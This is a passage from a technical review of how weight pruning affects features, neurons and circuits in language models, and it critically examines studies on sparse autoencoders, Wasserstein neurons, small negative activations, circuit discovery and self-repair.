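Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, and Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, pruned individual weights rather than whole neurons and studied how this affected what the models represent. Pruning weights leaves every neuron in place but changes what it computes, so neither experiment directly tests whether a neuron with small activations is redundant. They are relevant because perplexity and accuracy can't show which features a pruned model has lost. Many rare features could disappear with no change in perplexity, and perplexity could get worse even if most features survive.

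### How a sparse autoencoder yields candidate features

Features in superposition don't line up with single dimensions, so researchers need another way to find their directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$x\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j.$$

The list has more directions than $x$ has dimensions, and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any given $x$. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths until the sum is close to $x$. Each direction $d_j$ is a candidate feature, which researchers usually interpret by reading the texts on which $z_j$ is large.

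In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, red and green at full strength add up to the vector (1/2, √3/2). An SAE that had learned the three colour directions would rewrite this vector as 1 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue, values that can't be read from either coordinate alone.

The directions are only candidates because many different lists of directions can rebuild the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The SAEs shared 30 per cent of their features.

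### Which features survived

Borobia and colleagues pruned three small models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, by setting 20 to 60 per cent of the weights to zero without retraining. They chose the weights using either magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in the whole model, or Wanda, which also factors in the size of the activation each weight multiplies.

They then trained separate SAEs on the residual stream in a middle layer of each intact and pruned model. Each SAE had eight times as many directions as the stream has dimensions and used 64 of them per token. A feature of the intact model counted as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At 30 per cent sparsity, 79.4 per cent of Gemma 2's features survived Wanda and 21.3 per cent survived magnitude pruning.

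They also sorted the intact model's features into fifths by firing frequency. The table shows survival for all features and for the least and most frequent fifths, along with the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model and pruning | All features | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth | Perplexity, intact and pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% | 52.1% | 76.0% | 14.6% | 64.2 and 333 |
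| Gemma 3, Wanda, 30% | 66.9% | 85.2% | 35.1% | 64.2 and 822 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% | 30.6% | 65.2% | 0.6% | 64.2 and 34,020 |
| Gemma 2, magnitude, 30% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 13.0% | 410 and 2,359 |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 30% | 79.4% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 410 and 489 |
| Llama 3.2, magnitude, 50% | 51.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 17.7 and 2,583 |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 50% | 71.1% | 91.3% | 22.9% | 17.7 and 53.1 |

Rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones in every row. In 11 of the 17 conditions that Borobia and colleagues tested, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. They suggest that frequent features carry generic information and share many weights, so pruning is likely to remove some of those weights, while a rare feature relies on a few weights of its own.

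If Borobia and colleagues are right, weight pruning mostly spares rare features. This is surprising because neither the calibration statistics nor the average loss does much to protect them, as is also true of rarely firing neurons.

### What a shared seed could explain

But SAE features depend heavily on the random seed. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of the features matched. They attribute this to the many equivalent ways of decomposing the activations. Paulo and Belrose found a 30 per cent match, even though their SAEs had many more features. Differences in training and matching may account for some of the gap.

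The researchers used seed 0 as the reference when comparing intact and pruned models. At low sparsity, 50 to 80 per cent of features matched, 18 to 29 times the match rate between seeds. From this they conclude that they were measuring real effects of pruning.

The gap suggests instead that most of the matches come from something else that the SAEs for the intact and pruned models share, and the obvious candidate is their initial weights. Fewer than 4 per cent of features match between two SAEs trained on identical activations from the intact model. Pruning can only make the activations less alike, so if the SAEs for the intact and pruned models had started from unrelated weights, we would expect at most a few per cent of their features to match. Borobia and colleagues don't say whether the initial weights were the same, but using the same seed for both SAEs would normally make them so.

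If both SAEs started from the same random directions, that could also explain why rare features match best. In an SAE of this kind, a token changes only the directions of the 64 features it activates, so a feature that rarely fires gets few updates and its direction may stay close to where it began. Its directions in the two SAEs would then match whether or not pruning changed the model.

This can happen even if the directions move some way from the start. If each rotates by an angle $\theta$ from the shared start, in unrelated ways, the cosine between the final directions is about $\cos^2\theta$, which stays above 0.7 for $\theta$ below 33 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma 3's 1,152 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.03, so features that hardly moved would almost never match between different seeds.

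This explanation is a conjecture, but other experiments make it more plausible. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, noticed that SAE directions stay near their random starting points during training. When they forced every direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start, the SAEs explained only about 6 per cent less of the variance in the activations than ordinary ones. In synthetic data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth design, which Borobia and colleagues used, recovered 43 per cent but also missed most of the rare features.

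*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs across seeds and finds that the features that fail to reappear mostly respond to infrequent triggers, such as particular spellings. So rare features are the least reproducible when the starting weights differ and the most reproducible when only the model differs. We would expect this if their directions depend largely on the starting weights.

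When Borobia and colleagues removed 60 per cent of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude, only 1.2 per cent of its features survived. If rare features matched merely because they had barely moved, more of them should have matched here too. One possible explanation, which nobody has checked, is that the damage changes the model's activations so much that features which were rare in the intact model fire often in the pruned one, and so move.

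A simple control would be to train two SAEs on the intact model from the same initial weights but with the training text in a different order. If rare features still matched far more often than frequent ones, pruning wouldn't be needed to explain the pattern. Measuring how far each direction moved from its initial value would test the conjecture more directly.

The low survival of frequent features is also weaker evidence of damage than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that features that don't reappear individually often lie in a small subspace that does reappear. Suppose one SAE learns directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each direction has a cosine of at most 0.71 with any direction in the other SAE, so a little noise would push both below the threshold, although the two pairs span the same plane.

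### Surviving features in models that no longer work

The feature matches don't track how well a pruned model works. Borobia and colleagues' measurements of Gemma 3 contradict their statement that Wanda consistently does better than magnitude pruning. The model's perplexity was 286 with Wanda and 93.8 with magnitude pruning at 20 per cent sparsity, 822 and 333 at 30 per cent, and 9,315 and 4,472 at 40 per cent. Yet more features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning at 20 and 30 per cent.

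The two methods differ most in survival on Gemma 2, whose intact perplexity of 410 is far too high for a working model. Borobia and colleagues suspect a problem with the length of the texts. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) reports a perplexity of 212 for the same model after Wanda removed half its weights. The two studies may have used different text, but a pruned model's perplexity should not be this much lower than an intact one's.

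The two pruning methods differ in which weights they compare as well as in how they score them. Borobia and colleagues' magnitude pruning used a single threshold for the whole model, while Wanda compares weights only within a row. Magnitude pruning could therefore remove far more weights from some layers than from others. Uneven removal across layers probably also caused much of the damage when Eswar and colleagues ranked rows across whole models.

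Borobia and colleagues also tested whether SAEs that others had trained on intact models still work after pruning. An SAE for Gemma 3 left 1.1 per cent of the variance in activations unexplained in the intact model and 2.4 per cent after Wanda removed half the weights. They recommend that engineers keep using such SAEs at moderate sparsity. But the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020, so an SAE can accurately reconstruct the activations of a model that can no longer predict text.

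### Whether the surviving features matter more

Borobia and colleagues tested whether pruning spares the features that a model relies on. They selected the 100 features whose directions matched best between the intact and pruned models, and the 100 that matched worst. For each feature, they ran the model on 64 texts and replaced its residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, computed with that feature's strength set to zero. They measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

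In the intact Gemma 3, the average divergence was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The two groups differed by at most 1.2 per cent in any of the six models, three intact and three pruned. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance.

The experiment may have been unable to detect a difference. Rewriting the residual stream changes it even before any feature is set to zero, because the SAE reconstructs it imperfectly, missing 37 per cent of the variance in the intact Gemma 3. If Borobia and colleagues compared the result with the original model, as their description suggests, every measurement includes this error, which could be far larger than the effect of one feature.

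The size of the numbers supports the same conclusion. The SAE uses 64 of its 9,216 features on each token, so an average feature is active on 0.7 per cent of tokens. Across 64 texts, we would expect it to be active less than once at the final token, where the predictions were measured. An ablation could still act through earlier tokens, but an average divergence of 0.7 from removing such a rarely active feature is hard to believe.

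It's also odd that the two groups appear equally important. Given the survival figures, the best-matched features should tend to be rare, and deleting a feature that fires ten times as often should do more damage on average. A large error common to every measurement would hide this difference. The right comparison is between the model with the full reconstruction and the model with the same reconstruction minus one feature. Until someone makes that comparison, the result is weak evidence that surviving and lost features are equally important.

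### Keeping the autoencoder fixed

Gupte and colleagues avoided the matching problem by taking existing SAEs for four models and testing them, without retraining them, on the activations of pruned versions of those models. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) had found that an SAE trained on the original model works only slightly worse on a compressed model than an SAE trained for the compressed model. Gupte and colleagues wanted to explain when this holds.

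If pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, its output on input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. Gupte and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much worse the SAE's reconstruction can get, and the only part of the bound that depends on the pruning method is

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\Delta W x\|^2\big].$$

Magnitude pruning minimises the sum of the squared weights it removes, as if all inputs were equally large and uncorrelated. Wanda multiplies each squared weight by the mean square of its input but still ignores correlations. SparseGPT approximately minimises $\varepsilon^2$ itself.

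Correlations between inputs matter because the effects of removing two weights can cancel. Suppose two inputs always have the same value $a$, and their weights to one output are 1 and −1. Removing both weights changes the output by $-a+a=0$, so $\varepsilon^2$ is zero, but Wanda's estimate of the damage is $2a^2$. Its estimate of $a^2$ for removing either weight alone is correct, but adding the two estimates misses the cancellation.

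The table gives results for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B with half the weights removed. In the spurious correlation test, researchers delete the SAE features for an irrelevant property, such as gender, and check whether a profession classifier stops relying on that property. In the selectivity test, they delete the features for one class and check that classification gets worse only for that class. Higher scores are better in every row.

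| Measure | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Prediction quality with the reconstruction inserted | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Selectivity | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning barely changed the predictions the model made with the reconstruction inserted, but deleting features was less than half as effective after pruning. So a measure averaged over all features and tokens can miss serious damage to individual features, just as overall accuracy missed the loss of single classes in image networks.

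These results confirm, without relying on shared seeds, that Wanda preserves an SAE's features better than magnitude pruning. They are also mild evidence in favour of using activation size, since that is the main difference between Wanda's score and weight size alone. But they don't confirm the predicted order of all three methods, because Wanda did better than SparseGPT on most measures in this model. Gupte and colleagues also found the most damage in the middle layers, where $\varepsilon^2$ was lowest, and suggest that damage from earlier layers accumulates there. They did not report results by how often features fire, so it is still unknown whether pruning spares rare features.

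### Measuring entanglement by the shape of a neuron's output

Sawmya and colleagues studied neurons instead of SAE features, asking whether some neurons are harder to prune because they handle many features. In their work, a neuron is a row of a weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, and its output is the row's weighted sum before any nonlinearity.

Most of these outputs have a roughly Gaussian distribution over a text, but a few have several peaks or long tails. To measure the difference, Sawmya and colleagues first rescale a neuron's outputs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then calculate the Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian,

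$$\mathrm{WD}=\int_0^1\big|F^{-1}(u)-\Phi^{-1}(u)\big|\,du,$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the rescaled outputs and $\Phi$ is that of the Gaussian. In practice, this means sorting the outputs, lining them up with the same number of sorted Gaussian values, and averaging the gaps. Sawmya and colleagues call the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons and describe them as highly entangled.

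Because of the rescaling, the distance does not depend on activation size. A neuron whose outputs are between −0.01 and 0.01 gets the same score as one whose outputs are 1,000 times larger, if the two distributions have the same shape.

### Pruning entangled neurons

In Llama-3-8B, Sawmya and colleagues chose 3 per cent of the neurons in each linear layer of every feed-forward block and pruned only those neurons' weights with SparseGPT. Pruning the neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances did more damage than pruning those with the largest weights, variance or mean output, and far more than pruning random neurons. When they removed at least 95 per cent of the chosen neurons' weights, the model's performance on general and mathematical reasoning collapsed if the neurons had been chosen by Wasserstein distance, but not if they had been chosen at random.

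The shape of a neuron's output predicted its sensitivity better than two measures of size did. But the experiment compared only neurons with the largest values, so it did not test whether neurons with small outputs are safe to prune.

A second experiment limits how much weight we should put on this sensitivity. In Llama-2-7B, Sawmya and colleagues left the 3 per cent of neurons with the largest distances unpruned and pruned the others slightly more to keep the overall sparsity the same. At 50 per cent sparsity, perplexity was 6.26, compared with 6.22 when they pruned every neuron equally. At 80 per cent, it was 40.4 compared with 33.3. Protecting the Wasserstein neurons therefore made the model worse at both levels, even though at 80 per cent it raised the sparsity of the other neurons only to about 82.5 per cent.

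They also tested whether an entangled neuron needs different weights for different inputs. Their method, Sparse Expansion, sorts a layer's inputs into groups of similar vectors, with 16 groups in the main experiments. It makes a copy of the layer's weights, called an expert, for each group and prunes it with SparseGPT, using only that group's inputs. When the model runs, it sends each input to the expert for the nearest group.

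Separate experts could help when a neuron uses different inputs in different kinds of text. Suppose a neuron responds to one input in legal texts and another in recipes, and each input is zero in the other kind of text. An ordinary pruned neuron must keep both weights. With separate experts for legal texts and recipes, each copy of the neuron can drop the weight it doesn't use.

Sawmya and colleagues compare two neurons from Llama-2-7B at 90 per cent sparsity. One was close to Gaussian, with a distance of 0.050, and Sparse Expansion improved its accuracy by 18 per cent. The other had a distance of 0.524 and improved by 77 per cent. Improvement here is the error with one expert divided by the error with several, so the remaining errors were about 85 and 56 per cent of those with ordinary SparseGPT. Across a layer of Pythia-1.4B, distance predicted improvement better than the mean size or variance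 of the output did.

The benefit to the whole model was small at moderate sparsity. With half the weights removed, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 5.58 with Sparse Expansion and 5.71 with SparseGPT, compared with 5.12 for the intact model. Storing 16 copies of the weights also uses much more memory, so Sawmya and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to study neurons.

### Superposition or only an unusual distribution

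The experiments show that neurons with unusual output distributions are hard to prune. It's less clear that these neurons have much to do with superposition, and simple examples suggest that the distance could even decrease as superposition increases.

| Hypothetical neuron | Distance from a Gaussian |
|---|---|
| One on-or-off feature, present on half of all tokens | 0.54 |
| One on-or-off feature, present on 5% of tokens | 0.82 |
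| Sum of 100 independent features, each present on 5% of tokens | about 0.02 |

The last neuron, from the earlier discussion of cancellation, carries far more features than the others, but a sum of many independent contributions is close to Gaussian. The neurons with a single feature have distances at least as large as the 0.524 of the Llama-2-7B neuron. A neuron with two or three strong features could also have a large distance, so we can't tell from a large distance whether a neuron represents one feature or several.

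Sawmya and colleagues use a second measure, mapping difficulty, to connect the distance to entanglement. They reason that superposition forces features into similar directions, so an entangled neuron must often give very different outputs on similar inputs. To compute mapping difficulty, they first divide the gaps between outputs by their median and the distances between inputs by their maximum. They then take the ratio of output gap to input distance for each pair of inputs and average over pairs. Mapping difficulty is highly correlated with the distance.

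Part of this correlation may come from the formula itself. If all pairs of inputs were equally far apart, mapping difficulty would equal the mean output gap divided by the median output gap, a ratio that depends only on the output distribution. For a Gaussian, the ratio is about 1.18. For a neuron with one on-or-off feature present on 20 per cent of tokens, 68 per cent of pairs have almost no gap, so the median is close to zero and the ratio is very large. The neuron would look extremely entangled even though it represents only one feature.

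They also estimated how many Gaussian distributions it takes to describe each neuron's output. This number had almost no correlation with how much the neuron gained from experts. That is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on counting features, because if a neuron's output had a separate peak for each feature it handled, we would expect neurons with more peaks to gain more.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes this kind of entanglement as complementary to superposition, because here one neuron separates similar inputs, whereas in superposition several features share a neuron. It reports that in Pythia-1.4B, one Wasserstein neuron mainly separates "and" from other words, another picks out numbers, and a third responds selectively to determiners such as "the". These neurons look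 more like detectors of single grammatical features than like neurons shared by many unrelated ones. The paper also reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, ranking neurons by distance selects mostly the same ones as ranking them by mapping difficulty, and that ranking by asymmetry or by heaviness of the tails gives less overlap. This rules out asymmetry and heavy tails as simple explanations of the measure, but not the more general explanation that it detects unusual distributions.

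### Small negative outputs that matter

Kong and colleagues provide more direct evidence about small activations. With SiLU or GELU, a negative weighted sum gives a small negative output, never below about −0.28 for SiLU or −0.17 for GELU. Interpretability researchers have often ignored these outputs and looked only at a neuron's large positive ones.

Kong and colleagues chose the 1 per cent of neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances in each feed-forward layer and set their weighted sums to zero only when these were negative. As a control, they did the same to the neurons with the smallest distances, adding more neurons until perplexity had risen by about as much, which took about 40 per cent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy on a test in which the model must assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

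| Model | Intact | 1% Wasserstein neurons | 1% random neurons | Control with equal perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

Removing these small outputs from a few neurons reduced Llama and Mistral almost to chance performance. On a broader grammar test, scores fell much less, from 81.2 to 77.5 per cent in Llama. On eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, the control raised Llama's error by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for removing the small outputs.

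In eight of the ten token pairs that one Pythia-1.4B neuron separated most strongly, both tokens produced negative input sums, but of different sizes. GELU turns sums of −0.75 and −3 into outputs of about −0.17 and −0.004. Zeroing both outputs removes the difference, so the next layer can no longer use it to tell the tokens apart.

This is a good counterexample to the assumption that small outputs carry no information, but it has limits. In the three models in the table, SiLU's output is only the gate, so the neuron's full activation needn't be small. Kong and colleagues also removed all negative values of the chosen neurons, including the largest. Removing the negative values of a random 1 per cent of neurons had almost no effect, so most neurons can lose their negative outputs without much harm, at least when only a few lose them at once.

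## Choosing which units belong to a circuit

In interpretability research, a circuit is a small set of units that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a string of code with the right kind of quotation mark. To find a circuit, researchers have to decide which units to discard, which is much the same problem engineers face when they prune a model. But a circuit only has to perform one task, so a unit can be redundant for that task and still essential to the model.

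### Learning which nodes to keep

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Because each neuron has so few connections, the model should be less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

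They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The units, which they call nodes, are neurons, attention channels, and single dimensions that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

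Each node gets a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0. With mean ablation, the node's activation $x_i$ becomes

$$\mu_i+m_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is its average over the training text. A node that is on keeps its activation, and a node that is off stays at its average on every token. Gradient descent sets all the switches together, minimising the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. (A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.)

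This method keeps a node only if removing it would raise the task loss by more than the penalty for keeping it, so it doesn't rank nodes by activation size. If a neuron's activation is always 50, switching it off changes nothing, and the penalty removes it. If another neuron's activation varies by only 0.01 but the task depends on that variation, the neuron stays. Scaling a neuron's activation up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor makes no difference either. The method adjusts all the switches together, so whether it keeps one node can depend on what the others no longer supply. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits this way than by keeping the nodes with the highest attribution scores.

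Gao and colleagues did use size during training, however. After each step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. Their models also kept only the largest activations at each type of node, usually a quarter of them, and set the rest to zero. A model trained with this activation rule can learn to make important activations large, so its success doesn't justify applying the rule to a model trained without it.

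In one circuit, a smaller activation can also mean something different from a larger one. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a larger average represents deeper nesting. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens would give 0.2, and one would give 0.1. But two in 40 tokens would give 0.05, so a long nested list would look shallower than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake on long lists.

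### How much smaller the circuits are

At any given task loss, circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models of similar overall loss. We'd expect this if dense models spread features over more neurons. However, Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of edges, or nonzero weights between nodes. In a dense model, 10 inputs and 10 neurons have 100 edges between them, and 40 of each have 1,600. A dense circuit could therefore have 16 times as many edges with only four times as many nodes, or even fewer nodes if the sparse circuit lacked most of its possible edges.

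Ablating only the circuit's nodes also severely damaged performance on the task. But mean ablation is a fairly lenient test of the nodes outside the circuit. A stricter test, which replaces a discarded node's activation with values it took on other inputs, was much harder to pass in early experiments. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final logits, so the reported loss doesn't reflect deletion alone. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites a replication by Drori, who found that such circuits can be small and interpretable without being faithful to what the model computes.

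Their bracket circuit includes a case of redundancy that plain ablation misses. Two successive attention layers write nearly proportional values to the same dimension, and the second seems to amplify the first. Setting the second layer's contribution to zero raised the loss on general code by 0.004, but replacing it with a linear function of the first layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. As with the duplicated neurons in the first section, removing a unit with little increase in loss requires adjusting another to compensate. Gao and colleagues warn that using this adjustment freely could hide superposition.

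### Features that matter together

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, looked for circuits made of transcoder features instead of neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to several later layers. Researchers replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and then study which features the model needs.

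Chen and colleagues object that standard pruning treats importance as additive. Standard pruning scores each feature separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it can discard two features that have a large combined effect but little effect individually.

Their basic score compares a normal prompt with a corrupted one. For feature $f$ at token $t$, it is

$$S(f,t)=\sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\,W_f^{(s)}\big)\cdot\nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal L,$$

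where $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the prompts, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector it writes to layer $s$, and the gradient measures how much the result $\mathcal L$ depends on that layer's state. This is still an additive score, much like gradient times activation.

To correct it, they re-examine features near the cutoff. They pair each one with eight features that are safely above it and calculate the synergy of each pair:

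$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c)=M(\{b,c\})-M(\{b\})-M(\{c\}),$$

where $M$ is how much of the model's normal behaviour the features restore. If each restores 0.1 alone and the pair restores 0.5, the synergy is 0.3. The median over the eight pairs, if positive, raises the feature's score.

They tested this on two tasks: identifying which person in a sentence receives something, and completing a Python function's documentation. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model's predictions (lower is better) when they kept 50 or 200 feature occurrences per prompt.

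| Task and model | Activation size, 50 | Basic score, 50 | With synergy, 50 | Activation size, 200 | Basic score, 200 | With synergy, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 1.29 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Documentation, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Documentation, Gemma-2-2B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

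Using synergy to choose occurrences helps a little with 50 and hardly at all with 200. On the names task, 50 occurrences chosen with synergy did about as well as 75 chosen without it. The largest gain, 0.11, is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.6, though it could still be consistent when the two methods are compared prompt by prompt. Even with synergy, 200 occurrences recovered only 43 per cent of Llama's preference for the right name.

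The method may also miss many interactions. If a feature depends on just one of its eight partners, the median will barely change. Examining pairs can't reveal larger groups either, such as the four critical units that Qin and colleagues found.

The gap between activation size and the basic score is larger and doesn't close with 200 occurrences. This may be partly because activation size is measured only on the normal prompt. A feature that responds to any English sentence can be very active on both prompts, so it ranks high by activation size even though its $\Delta a_f$ is close to zero. Ranking features by the size of $\Delta a_f$ would show how much of the gap comes from using two prompts and how much from the gradient.

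### Large effects that cancel

Synergy is different from cancellation between units. Suppose two units act on the same logit, one adding 3 and the other subtracting 3.

| Removed | Contribution of the pair | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | none |
| The +3 unit | −3 | −3 |
| The −3 unit | +3 | +3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit alone changes the odds of that token by a factor of about 20, but removing both changes nothing, so the units are redundant only as a pair. But when contributions cancel inside one neuron, the next layer receives only their total, and the individual contributions can no longer be separated.

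Activation size is little help in choosing which units belong to a circuit, because it ignores outgoing weights. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 3, with weights of 1 and −1 to the same logit. Their contributions cancel, so removing both units would leave the logit unchanged, yet ranking by size may keep both. If the activations are instead 3 and 0.1, with weights of 1 and −30, the contributions still cancel, but ranking by size may remove only the second unit and shift the logit by 3.

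The effects on the logit are additive. Removing one unit changes the logit by −3, removing the other changes it by +3, and removing both changes it by 0, so the units have zero synergy on this measure. Adding their signed scores gives the correct total, but ranking units by absolute value discards the sign. Additivity also depends on the measure. If the loss is the squared change in the logit, removing either unit alone gives a loss of 9, and removing both gives 0 rather than the 18 expected if losses were additive.

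In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that about half the attention heads or neurons in every model they tested raised the target measure and about half lowered it. Their neurons are coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, which this report calls dimensions. They replaced activations with values from a different prompt instead of removing them. For example, they might run the model on "The nurse said that" with some values taken from "The man said that", and measure how the odds of "he" against "she" change.

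The observation is brief and includes no table of counts. We'd also expect an even split if the signs were random, and an even split doesn't mean the effects cancel, because one half could be much stronger. But if 100 units had effects of +3 and −3 in equal numbers, removing all of them would leave the total unchanged, while removing a random ten would typically change it by about 9.

Yan and colleagues also found that effects combine nonlinearly. They compared choosing the dimensions with the largest individual effects to choosing a set jointly, using a mask somewhat like that of Gao and colleagues. In GPT-2 Small, replacing 5 per cent of the dimensions gave a score of 85 with individual ranking and 146 with joint selection. At 15 per cent, the scores were 141 and 8,655.

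The scale exaggerates this difference because the score is the factor by which the odds change, minus 1. If ten units each double the odds, each scores 1 alone, but together they multiply the odds by 1,024 and score 1,023, even though their effects on the log odds only add up. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 to 15 per cent raises the result by 0.5 with individual ranking and by 4.1 with joint selection. Joint selection is still much better, unless a few prompts dominate the averages.

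Attention heads in GPT-2 Small show much less of this. On a test of gender bias, the best 40 per cent of heads scored 0.114 when chosen by their individual effects and 0.119 when chosen jointly. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, replacing more heads in order of their individual effects lowered the score on a similar test, from 0.450 at 10 per cent to 0.366 at 40 per cent. If about half the heads raise the score individually, all of the top 40 per cent should, so the decline must come from interactions between heads.

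### When later layers compensate

The +3 and −3 example assumes that removing one unit leaves the other unchanged. In a deep network the other may change, because later units respond to earlier ones. When later components compensate for the ablation of an earlier one, researchers call it self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) lists McGrath and colleagues, who wrote *The Hydra Effect* (2023), among those who observed self-repair in attention layers. The 2026 paper also describes a related correction between layers that occurs several times on nearly every token, without any ablation.

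Removing one unit at a time is a poor test of redundancy because other units can compensate. Suppose a main unit contributes 3 to a logit, and a later backup contributes nothing while the main unit is intact but 2 when it is removed. Removing the main unit lowers the logit by 1, removing the backup changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 3. The backup can therefore have zero activation in the intact model and still matter once the main unit is removed.

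*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for such backups by removing the main circuit and then measuring which previously weak components have become important. Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested transcoder features one at a time. On average, only about 255 features in Llama-3.2-1B and 185 in Gemma-2-2B had any measurable effect. Chen and colleagues attribute these low counts to redundancy and compensation. Beyond about 200 features, their one-at-a-time ranking was no better than chance.

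Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair often involves no backup. They propose that a later unit was already opposing the earlier one before the ablation. Its response follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the signed strength of the signal from the earlier component, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on that signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the response.

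Suppose the earlier unit adds 3 to the logit and the later one always subtracts half of whatever the earlier one adds, for a total of 1.5. Removing the earlier unit also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 1.5 instead of 3. The later unit seems to have repaired half the damage, although it kept following the same rule. If it subtracted the full 3, removing the earlier unit would change nothing, but removing the later one would raise the logit by 3.

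Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of 81 later directions followed the straight-line law in four models. All the evidence comes from one task, judging factual claims, so it doesn't rule out backups in other tasks.

A backup may be barely active in the intact model and become active after another unit is ablated, so its small activation makes it look unimportant. This problem doesn't arise with counterweights, which are already active in the intact model and weaken after the ablation. If most self-repair comes from counterweights, self-repair is a reason to distrust single ablations but a weaker reason to keep units with small activations.

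### Large weights that do little

Superposition could also leave useless connections between units. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for these in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It rewrites the model as about 331 million virtual weights, each the direct effect of one token, position or feature on another feature, attention score or logit. These all pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so training can't set each one independently. Interference weights are the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

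For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit increases the logit for "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other contributions to the logits usually outweigh it.

These are weights, which stay fixed after training, whereas activations change with the input. The study therefore tests whether the size of a connection shows that it is useful, and not whether a neuron with small activations is redundant. But activation size does enter its alternative measure. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, its effectiveness is

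$$\frac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

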